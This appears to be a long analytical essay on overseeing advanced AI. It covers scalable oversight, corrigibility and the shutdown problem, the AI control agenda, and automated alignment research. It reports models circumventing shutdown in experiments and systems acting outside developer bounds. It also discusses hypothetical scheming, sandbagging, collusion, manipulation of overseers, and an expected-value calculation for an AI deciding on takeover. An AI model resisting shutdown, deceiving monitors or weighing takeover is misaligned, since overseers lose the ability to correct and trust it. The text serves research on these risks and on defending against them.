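Gumbau Mezquita, whose results on self-modifying systems came up earlier, argues that adding supervisors cannot guarantee an AI's future reliability. He imagines a tower in which each AI certifies the one below. A supervisor much weaker than the system it audits can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, and something may go wrong in the rest. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this must also be a general AI, so its future reliability cannot be certified either. Adding another supervisor moves the problem up a level, and a finite tower always has an unsupervised system at the top.

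The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a strong supervisor must be able to run any program, but he doesn't show that it must rewrite itself. Developers could freeze the supervisor and replace it only after a fresh check. A frozen supervisor might fall behind the system it oversees, but that depends on how fast the gap grows, which the theorem doesn't cover.

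His argument about weak supervisors also needs a qualification, because it assumes that the inputs the supervisor will check are fixed in advance. This lets him construct a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. A supervisor can choose the inputs at random instead. If a system misbehaves on 1 percent of its inputs, the chance that 500 random checks all miss this is less than 1 percent.

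Random checks are almost useless against a system that misbehaves on one input in a trillion. Interactive proofs avoid this problem by representing a logical formula as a polynomial. Changing the formula's value for a single combination of inputs changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so a few random questions are enough to expose a false claim about the formula. Nobody knows how to represent an AI system's behavior in the world so that one instance of misbehavior would change the representation almost everywhere.

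The theorem is therefore an argument against certainty, and only for supervisors of the kind it describes. It doesn't show that failure is likely, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a particular system ever fails in this way is an empirical question. He criticises the practice of testing a system to 99.9 percent confidence, letting it change and testing it again, because a system could pass every test and still fail just outside the tested range. That is true, but an engineer who claims 99.9 percent confidence already accepts that failure is possible. If each step independently had a 99.9 percent chance of success, ten steps would all succeed about 99 percent of the time, and a thousand steps about 37 percent of the time.

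*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight (2026)* offers formal guarantees for overseeing AI agents while they work, partly using conformal methods. These methods use past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate on future cases below a set level. In their standard form, they assume that future cases are drawn in the same way as past ones. A system that behaved well during calibration and waited for a better opportunity to misbehave would break this assumption, so the promised error rate would be hardest to justify in the situations where people most need it to be reliable.

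### Questions without a known check

How well a weaker judge can check a stronger system's work depends heavily on the task. If the system offers a formal proof or the factors of a number, a simple program can check them. Software is harder to check, but debate can still help. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a dispute about a complex code change narrows to which version of a library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

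Suppose a government asks whether to sign a 30-year treaty. Two debaters might narrow their disagreement to whether a rival would cheat in the twentieth year if its economy were in trouble. The judge can't look this up. You can judge a move in Go by having two strong programs finish the game and counting the score, but nobody can run the next 30 years in advance, and even afterwards people might disagree about whether signing was the right decision. Irving and colleagues say that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

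Debaters could still help in such cases by admitting ignorance. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who does this and shows that the ignorance is justified, because people would then at least learn that they were relying on a guess. They recognise that it is hard to keep debaters from admitting ignorance too often or too rarely. People would notice if debaters did it so often that debate became useless. But they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't win by pointing that out.

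A good record on questions with checkable answers is also weak evidence of how the system answers other questions if it can tell the two kinds apart. It would have a reason to answer honestly only when somebody could catch it lying. Overseers can make the two kinds harder to distinguish by including questions that seem impossible to check but whose answers they already know, such as forecasts of events that have already happened but that the system hasn't heard of. They have few such questions about strategy over decades, and the system may well recognise them.

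## Would a system that accepts correction stay under human control?

Overseers would need far fewer safeguards if the system let people correct it even when it could stop them. This disposition to accept correction and shutdown, without resisting or manipulating anyone, is called corrigibility. Researchers have defined it precisely and proved theorems about idealised agents that have it. They have had much less success showing that training would produce such an agent. It is also unclear whether people could keep up with a superintelligence that wanted to serve them.

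### Why a machine might resist shutdown

A machine can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, as long as it has a goal that it cannot achieve once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because a robot reprogrammed to make tea won't fetch the coffee either.

In 2015, Nate Soares and three colleagues described how a corrigible agent would behave. It would tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it would not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button broke, the agent would tend to repair the measure or at least tell the programmers. It would also preserve their ability to correct it as it modified itself or created other systems. Without this last requirement, a machine could shut down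 when told to while a copy of it kept running elsewhere.

An early proposal was to compensate the machine for what it would lose by shutting down, so that it had no incentive to avoid shutdown. But as Carey and Everitt explain in *Human Control*, a machine that is indifferent to shutdown also has no incentive to keep its shutdown button working, or to avoid building other machines that ignore the button.

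The coffee argument is weaker if a machine has several goals. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying on may serve one goal and frustrate another, such as respecting people's wishes. To conclude that a machine would resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to a catastrophe, we would need to know its goals and how it weighs them.

Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading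 models by explaining to them either how to comply or why people wanted the shutdown.

These results suggest that the models were mostly trying to finish the task and were unsure which instruction took priority. That is reassuring about their motives, but it is also roughly what the coffee argument predicts, because some of them interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing, even though they had no instinct to survive.

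### The off-switch game

A machine that aims to help people but is uncertain about what helps has a reason not to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose only aim is to benefit a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20. If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to a human who always decides correctly, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 20 = 4.6, which is still much better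 than acting or switching off.

If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, the human can no longer tell it anything useful and might block a good action by mistake.

| Robot's belief | Act | Switch off | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of −20 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Certain of +10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

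The certain robot loses 1 by deferring to the fallible human, so it does better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains by deferring if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also prove that a robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to defer unless the human is perfectly rational. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

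The robot can stop deferring before it is completely certain. With the same payoffs and a human who errs 10 percent of the time, deferring is best only when the robot's probability that the action is good is between about 18 and 95 percent. If the human errs 30 percent of the time, the range shrinks to about 46 to 82 percent. A superintelligence would probably defer less, both because it would probably be more confident than today's systems about what its actions will do and because people would probably make more mistakes in judging its proposals.

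If the robot's confidence is justified, people benefit on average when it ignores them. But people want an off switch mainly for when the robot is wrong, and a robot that is wrongly 97 percent confident will also ignore them. Designers could make the robot less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value to the human, and that its value falls more steeply when it has more options.

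"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in its model. If the robot could learn about the human in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather the information it needed, and then decide for itself. The theorems assume that the robot already has the right aim, and don't address how to train a robot to have it.

### Agents with preferences about the button

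In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) starts with a trained agent that may want almost anything. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. For instance, the agent might expect a 50 percent chance that people will press the button, and be able to lower that chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent.

His First Theorem is that an agent meeting six conditions will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it would rather stay on, and try to get it pressed if it would rather shut down. Most of the conditions, such as thinking one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome, are hard to object to. The most questionable is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, except for what the tampering leads to.

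An agent would avoid the problem if it had no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows how hard this is. Suppose an agent looks for facts and can find between zero and five, either in a short run that ends in an early shutdown or in a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Assume also that its preferences are transitive, don't depend on which other options are available, and are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or considers them equally good. If it considers three facts in a short run exactly as good as three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

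The Third Theorem shows that the time and effort needed to interfere with the button can't be relied on to deter an agent that is at all patient. Suppose the agent would rather find five facts today and seven tomorrow than six today and five tomorrow, and would rather find six today and five tomorrow than find six today and then shut down. It must then prefer five today and seven tomorrow to six today and a shutdown, so it is willing to find one fact fewer today if this prevents the shutdown. More patient agents will sacrifice more, and most useful work requires patience.

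Thorstad objects that none of this describes an agent that people have *asked* to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can also be evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to tampering with the button after they have asked it to stop. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the theorems alone show that shutdown will fail. Thornley replies that developers understand their systems too poorly to be confident that they have trained in a general and strong enough aversion to tampering. The disagreement is largely about training, which the theorems don't cover.

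Thornley proposes giving up completeness. Someone may be unable to choose between careers in law and music, and remain unable to after the law firm offers another £100 a year. They don't find the careers equally good, because if they did, the extra £100 would lead them to choose law. An agent could similarly prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length but have no preference between runs of different lengths. It would then have no reason to spend effort on getting a longer run, and would have a reason not to if that effort left it with fewer facts in a run of any given length.

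Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have preferences of this kind in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to choose the game's length almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within that length. Thorstad thinks such agents give up too much. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the trained agent often doesn't press it even if the longer game offers far more coins.

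Some of this loss is intended, since overseers may not want a machine to postpone its shutdown to get more done. But the same indifference could be a nuisance if it led a robot to treat a fall down the stairs as just another way for its run to end. The experiments show that this kind of training can work in simple games, but not whether it would work for a system that understands what shutdown is and plans over months.

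### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt avoid the question of what an agent wants and define good shutdown behaviour by what happens. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the human asks, along with any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that the human asks whenever shutting down would be better than continuing, given what the human can observe.
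- **Caution:** shutting it down does no harm on average, compared with a neutral outcome of zero.

They prove that such an agent benefits the human, or at least does no harm on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks the agent to stop and it obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good on average as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping has an average value of at least zero. Caution rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable, like the water system described earlier.

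The proof doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, but its conditions get harder to meet as the capability gap grows. Vigilance has to hold with probability one, and a human who can't follow the agent's actions might achieve that only by always asking for shutdown. The definition also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant human wouldn't stop it.

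Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that picks the most useful behaviour satisfying all three conditions. It requires the human's true values as an input, because vigilance and caution are defined in terms of them. If developers could write those values down, they could build a machine to pursue them and would have much less need for an off switch. The theorem therefore gives developers conditions to aim for, but they still need a way to train a system that meets them without knowing everything that people value. None of the earlier methods Carey and Everitt examined does this without strong assumptions.

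### Putting obedience above the task

Another approach is to reward the machine for deferring, whatever it believes about the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving shutdown instructions absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could make up for ignoring one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) develops a similar idea with five separate scores. In order of importance, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

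The machine maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh deference. If the task's value always lies between −20 and 20, the weights might be 84 (for deference), 43, 42, 41 and 1 (for the task). The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission. The robot that was certain its action was worth +10 would still gain 1 on the task by ignoring a human who errs 10 percent of the time, but it would lose 168 on deference, so it waits.

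Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single round of this game is to wait for the human, preserve the switch, tell the truth and avoid irreversible effects. This holds even when the human is somewhat irrational or the two sides have different information. That is an improvement on machines that defer only when they expect it to help. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving the human more information can make such a machine less likely to wait. Nayebi also proves that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a machine can wait for a human who then approves something harmful.

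A second theorem allows for imperfect training and shows that in a single round the chance of failure is at most proportional to the errors. The abstract calls these mean-squared errors, but the theorem requires the learned total to be close to the true one in *every* possible situation. Developers can measure average error on the examples they have, but a low average doesn't rule out a large error elsewhere. A capable machine may also seek out situations in which its learned scores are wrong, since an action can look best because its score is too high.

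Nayebi's extension to many rounds covers only machines that hardly plan ahead. The machine values each round γ times as much as the one before, and Nayebi requires three safety margins to each exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the task's maximum value. One margin is smaller than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while M is more than four times that weight, because the three weights above it are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1/8, so γ must be less than 1/9. For a given error, the bound on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each added round.

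Nayebi also recognises that if an attacker can rewrite the machine, no procedure can decide in general whether the modified machine will ever violate corrigibility, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. Checking a fixed number of steps is still feasible. Nayebi says that current measures of honesty and low impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (chunks of text), but that agents working for hours will need richer data. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of covering enough cases and generalising from them. That may be most of the difficulty in controlling a system more capable than the people who label the cases.

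### The slow executive

Even if developers solve all of this and build a superintelligence that sincerely wants people to direct it, Aguirre thinks people still couldn't meaningfully control it. In his story of the chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of her company's speed, diverging goals add to her difficulties, but here we can assume that her staff are entirely loyal.

If she takes one day off, 50 days pass at the company. If the company works round the clock, that is 1,200 hours of work, or 30 ordinary working weeks. After a two-week holiday, she returns to a company that has run without her for almost two years. Even if she never takes a day off, a year at the company lasts only 7.3 of her days, so at eight hours' work a day she has about 58 hours to run it. If 1,000 decisions need her attention that year, she has three and a half minutes for each, including the time it takes to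 explain it to her.

Her staff will have to decide what she sees and how to summarise it, and her choices will depend heavily on their summaries. Even if they are honest, they have to leave out nearly everything. She might end up approving whatever they recommend.

But loyal staff could also wait. If she wants a full day to think about a merger, they can put it on hold for 50 days. She could make up to seven such decisions in a company year, and set rules in advance for the rest. Aguirre's argument therefore shows that control would cause long delays, not that control is impossible. The delays could still be decisive, since a rival whose staff don't wait might finish the merger before she decides.

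People also often direct experts whose work they don't understand. Patients decide whether to have surgery they couldn't perform, and ministers set policy for departments whose work they could never read in full. The essay *What Success Might Look Like* gives a fictional example of how this might work with a superintelligence. Alice runs a company whose AI, SuperMind, does research far beyond her understanding. A copy of SuperMind called Bob spends the night working out how to explain the research to her, and other companies' AIs check his work. In the morning he takes her through interactive models for several hours, she asks questions, and they settle on a few decisions for her to make.

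The essay recommends giving instructions at the right level of abstraction. It describes a comedy sketch in which clients insist that an expert draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The clients would have done better to tell him what they wanted the lines for. Alice needs to know how a new data centre will affect the people living nearby, but not how it works. She can often judge those effects even if she couldn't have designed any part of the centre.

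This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can direct what they don't understand. But patients can get a second opinion from another surgeon, and courts and licensing boards staffed by other people can punish a bad surgeon. Alice gets her second opinions from other AIs. The essay acknowledges that Charlie, whose job is to question the AIs and give them feedback, couldn't catch one that intended to deceive him. The essay also assumes that researchers have solved alignment and that a global institution sets the rules. It shows what Alice could do with a trustworthy Bob, but not how she would know he was trustworthy.

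### Control by consent

In Alice's world, people can no longer force the AIs to do anything, and a superintelligence that wanted to take over could. Alice is in charge because the AIs consent. If control means being able to direct and stop a system regardless of what it wants, she doesn't have it. She might have it under Chin and colleagues' wider definition, since she sets goals and reliably achieves them, but only as long as the AIs remain willing.

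We sometimes say that people control something that could overpower them. Most people would say, for example, that an elected government controls its loyal army, even though the army could overthrow it. This arrangement is fairly stable partly because a coup needs many officers to act together, and each of them risks being the only one to try. Billions of copies of SuperMind might not have this difficulty. According to the essay, the copies will probably diverge with experience. But they all start from the same weights and could share the same flaw. AIs from other companies would be a better check if their developers had trained them differently enough.

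It also matters what the AIs are consenting to. Carey and Everitt propose testing for control by asking what would happen if people changed their minds. They imagine a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what she says, but has worked out what she really wants and so shuts down at the right times. She gets good results but has no control, because the chatbot still wouldn't obey her if obedience were all she wanted. A superintelligence that follows orders only when it agrees with them is not much better, since the orders make no difference. If it also follows orders it disagrees with, that deserves to be called human control, even though the system could refuse.

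If a machine accepts correction, people can fix many of the mistakes they made in designing it. For example, if it turns out to care too much about economic growth, they can tell it to stop and change its goals, and it will cooperate. A fault in its willingness to accept correction is much more dangerous, because once the machine is powerful enough, nobody can repair that fault without its permission. People would have to find and fix the fault while they could still switch the machine off against its will.

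## What does the AI control agenda claim, and where does it say it stops?

The AI control agenda is meant for the period when people can still switch a machine off against its will, and so don't have to rely on its willingness to accept correction. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris set it out in January 2024 in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They argue that developers should make sure their safeguards prevent any unacceptable result, such as a system copying itself out of the company's computers or hacking its data centres, even if the systems are misaligned and deliberately try to defeat those safeguards. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think developers could meet this standard for early transformative AI without any fundamental research breakthrough.

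AI control researchers use "control" more narrowly than most people who write about superintelligence. The podcast episode *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (AXRP, 2024) distinguishes aligned AI systems, which don't want to take over the world, from controlled ones, which couldn't even if they tried. By this definition, nobody controls SuperMind, the superintelligence described earlier that obeys only because it consents to.

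### Assuming the worst about motives

Companies that are serious about security assume that some of their employees may be working for someone else. They try to screen such people out, but they also design their systems so that one dishonest employee can't do much damage. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want developers to take the same approach to AI systems that might be scheming.

This gives developers two lines of defence, because a scheming system can cause a catastrophe only if both alignment and control have failed. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a system is scheming, and a 10 percent chance that a scheming system would defeat the safeguards. The chance of a catastrophe from scheming is then 2 percent. The 10 percent has to reflect how the safeguards perform against a hostile system, and their record with friendly systems is little evidence of that. So developers can test the safeguards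 as if the system were scheming without believing that it probably is.

The assumption covers only deliberate subversion. Shlegeris explains this limit in an online reply to John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which argues that most of the danger comes from later, stronger systems. The control problem includes getting useful research out of a system that is trying to sabotage it, but not out of one that does poor work without scheming, although some safeguards might help with other failures too.

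Greenblatt and Shlegeris also count control as successful if a scheming system misbehaves but people catch it before it causes a catastrophe. They expect that catching it would make the misalignment obvious, and that the developer would then be much more likely to shut the system down until someone had a credible solution. That is plausible, but it depends on how the developer and its competitors react, which no safeguard on the system can guarantee.

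### Why ability is easier to test

Suppose a shop owner wants to know whether a new cashier will steal. Watching him for a month wouldn't settle it, because a patient thief would behave well for that long. She could instead check whether *anyone* at that till could take money without the evening count revealing it, perhaps by asking a colleague to try. If the colleague fails after many attempts, she has some evidence that the count would reveal a theft, even though she knows nothing about the cashier's character.

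Greenblatt and Shlegeris make a similar argument about AI. However well a model behaves, it might be doing so to appear aligned, and they knew of no technique that could rule this out. But developers can have a red team, people who play the attacker, look for ways the model could defeat the safeguards and try to train it to use them. If the red team is at least as good as the model at finding attacks and still fails, the model would probably fail too.

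The red team has several advantages over a model. It can spend months on an attack, it knows the safeguards, and it can try again after a failure. A model may have little time to think and little information about the safeguards, and if people catch it once, its position is likely to get much worse.

Testing a model's ability is still difficult because the model may deliberately perform badly. In *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a dialogue with Greenblatt, a critic also worries that a system may be far better at pursuing its own goals than at anything people can get it to demonstrate. Greenblatt agrees that this could be a serious problem, especially if some of the system's abilities are far beyond human level.

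He and Shlegeris therefore think that if such tests put the chance of a catastrophe from a scheming system below 1 percent, the real figure is probably between 5 and 20 percent, because the tests may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the tests are sound and the risk is 1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that the red team missed something and the risk is 50 percent. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 percent. Five points of that come from the possibility that the tests are wrong, so reducing the measured 1 percent to zero would still leave an overall risk of 5 percent.

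They also leave out of the safety argument any evidence from a model's internal activity, such as the output of a detector trained to recognise dangerous plans there. The detector could work only if a scheming model represents its plans in a form the detector was trained to recognise, and they don't know what experiment would show this convincingly. Developers could still use such a detector as an extra precaution.

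The argument has two other important assumptions. One is that some fairly capable models are too weak to scheme, so people can trust them to help oversee stronger ones. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were confident of this for GPT-4, but they say they would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were carefully colluding against people. The other is that systems do most of their long reasoning in text that people can read. If systems reasoned at length in some internal form instead, people would find it harder to notice them planning an attack and to be sure they couldn't think of better attacks than the red team. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think control might still work in that case, but they call such reasoning one of the main reasons early transformative AI could be uncontrollable.

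### What the evidence on loss of control can show

In 2026 several AI systems acted outside the bounds their developers had set, as in the attack on Hugging Face mentioned earlier. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be careful about treating such cases as proof that AI systems already scheme, or, since people found out about them, as proof that oversight works. Its search covered studies only up to August 2025, so it doesn't assess these incidents.

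They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate without human help. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not of how likely loss of control is. The evidence on autonomous replication was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned slightly against it.

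None of the studies received the top grade for how well its results apply to the real world. One tested 16 models in scenarios where they faced shutdown and could preserve their goal only by taking a harmful action. The models may have been trying to survive or just solving the problem they were given.

A real incident avoids some of this artificiality, but it doesn't by itself show what the system was trying to do. A system might break into a computer because it has a hidden plan, or because it is pursuing its assigned task too zealously. Uuk and colleagues also warn that people may be unable to detect the most serious incidents, trace them to a cause or recover from them, so they consider monitoring necessary but insufficient. A year with no known serious incidents would therefore be less reassuring than it sounds, particularly if systems were getting better at hiding what they did.

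The review provides even less evidence about whether control works, because Uuk and colleagues mostly assessed what systems can do, not whether strict safeguards could stop them. They note that researchers dispute whether any safeguards could be sufficient for highly capable systems, and that weak evidence about existing systems doesn't refute the theoretical arguments about stronger ones. This uncertainty supports preparing for scheming before anyone has proved that it occurs, as the agenda does, but doesn't show that the preparations would be good enough.

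### How capable a system can be

Greenblatt and Shlegeris describe three thresholds. A system is *very dangerous* if it could cause an existential catastrophe without countermeasures. It is *transformatively useful* if it could substantially reduce the risk from later systems, probably by making research and some other work much faster, perhaps by a factor of 30. It is *uncontrollable* if it is so good at evading safeguards or sabotaging tests that controlling it isn't feasible.

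The AI control agenda's central prediction is that AI systems will become very dangerous and transformatively useful before they become uncontrollable. The agenda is meant for systems that have reached that level of danger and usefulness but can still be controlled. If systems became useful enough only once they were uncontrollable, the agenda would not apply to any of them.

They don't claim to have proved this prediction. They are optimistic mostly because they thought through many cases and concluded that it would be very hard for a system to get around every measure a careful developer could feasibly take. They admit that each control technique they have considered has some conditions under which an untrusted model could defeat it.

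They are much clearer about "wildly superintelligent" systems, where they expect it to be impossible to ensure safety without relying on alignment or on some other method that doesn't treat the model as a black box. Control in their sense requires a small enough capability gap between the model and the people and trusted AIs overseeing it, whose abilities are limited. If the gap gets too large, the safeguards stop working and developers can no longer tell whether they work. Developers could easily miss the failure, because a test that no longer measures anything can still give a passing result.

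Control doesn't stop working at a precise level of capability. In his reply to Wentworth, Shlegeris says control techniques probably still reduce the risk from systems that are "moderately superintelligent", and adds "whatever that means". It is hard to be more exact, partly because a system can be far ahead of people at one thing and not at another. A program that is far better than people at Go is no threat to its overseers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry about hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or arguments. They expect control to fail if a system can do things in these areas that a team of people couldn't do or understand, even with good tools and months to work. The same system might be unremarkable at most other tasks.

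They thought this probably wouldn't happen with early transformative AI, in part because language models' strengths and weaknesses across broad tasks weren't wildly different from people's. But they acknowledged relying on only a few examples. To know whether the agenda still applies, a developer therefore needs to examine the system's most dangerous abilities, since its average ability could be misleading.

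The limit also depends on who oversees the system. With a more capable assistant they could trust, developers might be able to control a system that would otherwise be too strong for them. They could also impose tighter restrictions and accept less useful work. Greenblatt and Shlegeris guess that control might take about 10 percent of a company's resources once AI has made the company's work twice as fast. They don't say how that share would grow afterward, but they expect that for sufficiently powerful models, any safeguards that still worked would be too inefficient to be practical.

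### Options and motivations

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes controlling what an AI wants from controlling what it can do. On his account, an AI goes rogue if it prefers its best option for going rogue to its best option for cooperating. Developers can change which one it prefers by changing its motivations or its options.

For example, suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 30. It will attempt a takeover if it thinks the chance of success is above 30 percent. Safeguards that reduce this chance from 60 to 20 percent will make it cooperate, although an attempt would still succeed one time in five. But if the AI values cooperation at only 5, it will attempt a takeover even with a 20 percent chance of success.

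Carlsmith says that restricting an AI's options "isn't all or nothing", because even imperfect safeguards can keep an AI from trying to defeat them if its motivations are not too bad. Control researchers can't count on this benefit, because they assume that the AI is hostile and looking for an opportunity. They have to ask how often the safeguards would fail if the AI did try to defeat them.

Carlsmith also discusses making cooperation more attractive to an AI, for instance by rewarding it for reporting its own misalignment. The developer would have to find out what the AI wanted, and the AI would have to believe it would get the reward. He thinks this approach is most promising for weaker systems, because a superintelligence that could take over might get more of what it wanted that way.

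Control restricts what a system can do without changing its motivations, so safety depends on where the system is running. If thieves copied a controlled system onto their own computers, it might be extremely dangerous even if it had been harmless inside the company, whereas an aligned system would still have good aims. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore object to calling a system "aligned" when it is only safe under supervision. Someone who believes the system is aligned may see no need to keep watching it.

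Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty with restricting an AI's options is that an advanced AI may find strategies that people couldn't have thought of, or couldn't recognise even while the AI was carrying them out. These are different problems, since people may recognise a plan they couldn't have devised. As the system improves, it will probably find more plans that people can't detect.

Carlsmith says that restricting an AI's options could in principle work even against a superintelligence, but he expects that people would need superhuman help to find and block its strategies. If the helpers were untrusted AIs, they might collude with the system they were supposed to restrain, perhaps in ways that people couldn't detect, and he calls relying on them "extremely dicey". If the helpers were trustworthy, developers would probably have already succeeded in giving them good motivations. So he thinks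 that heavy reliance on restricting options should be temporary, and that developers will probably need a mature science of controlling motivations by the time they build full superintelligence.

### The agenda and the impossibility arguments

The containment theorem is consistent with these claims. It rules out a single procedure that correctly identifies harm in every possible program, but a developer who follows the control agenda only has to deal with one particular system. The developer can block many harmless actions that look suspicious without losing control, though this may make the system less useful. The safeguards also don't have to last forever, because the agenda is for a limited period.

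The developer also accepts some risk. If there is a 20 percent chance that a system is scheming, and a 5 to 20 percent chance that a scheming system would cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards, the total risk from scheming is 1 to 4 percent. Yampolskiy would say this is far too high when humanity's survival is at stake. He may be right, but we can't determine from a theorem about arbitrary programs what risk is acceptable. That also depends on the alternatives. A 4 percent risk is much harder to justify if the developer could wait than if a competitor is about to run a similar system with no safeguards.

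Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept much of what Yampolskiy and Aguirre say about superintelligence. When testing, they assume that a system has aims its overseers would block, and they expect safeguards to have flaws that a wildly superintelligent system could exploit. But they disagree that this makes control hopeless while the capability gap is small. In *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, Greenblatt accepts a summary stating that control schemes will by default fail at some point as AI systems become more competent. The exceptions depend on using the controlled systems to solve the larger problem, learn how to control much smarter systems, or make it easier for people to agree on how cautiously to proceed.

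Shlegeris likewise writes in his reply to Wentworth that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". The limit he and Greenblatt describe applies only to safeguards that work whatever the system wants and don't depend on understanding its internals. They leave open the possibility that alignment, or a much better understanding of how models work, could make a superintelligence safe where those safeguards fail. In the meantime, they think developers should hold off on building wildly superintelligent systems for as long as weaker ones could solve the most critical problems.

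## Could safely used early systems solve the problem of later ones?

Weaker systems might solve critical problems, including how to make superintelligence safe. Much of the long-term value of the AI control agenda depends on whether controlled systems could help with that problem. If they couldn't, people might use early systems safely and still be no better prepared for later ones.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe one version of the plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Developers build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that the agents aren't scheming, then give them a growing share of alignment research as the agents improve. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail catastrophically even if no agent is scheming, because the agents might produce a safety assessment that is convincing but wrong. The developers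 would then deploy a misaligned system, believing it was safe.

### Work that only looks right

John Wentworth made a similar argument against the control agenda in January 2025, in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He thinks 2 to 20 percent is a sensible estimate of the chance that early systems scheme successfully. But he expects most of the danger to come from superintelligence, and thinks preventing scheming in early systems does little to reduce that danger.

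In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers most typical, a company builds an early system that greatly speeds up research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The system produces what he calls slop, a proposal that looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. The alignment team can't try the proposal on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and the team has only worked with weaker systems. The team concludes that the problem is solved, the company goes ahead, and nobody finds the mistake in time. Even a perfect test for scheming wouldn't have exposed the faulty proposal, because the early system wasn't scheming.

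Asking the system to attack its own proposal might not help. Wentworth thinks it is much easier to find an argument that persuades a particular team than to solve the problem, so the team may get a persuasive argument with a subtle, fatal gap. The company might also implement a simplified version of a good proposal, or never ask for one. A commenter objected that no technical research can fix bad leadership. Wentworth replied that research can help, because companies find it easier and cheaper to do the right thing in a field as well understood as electrical engineering.

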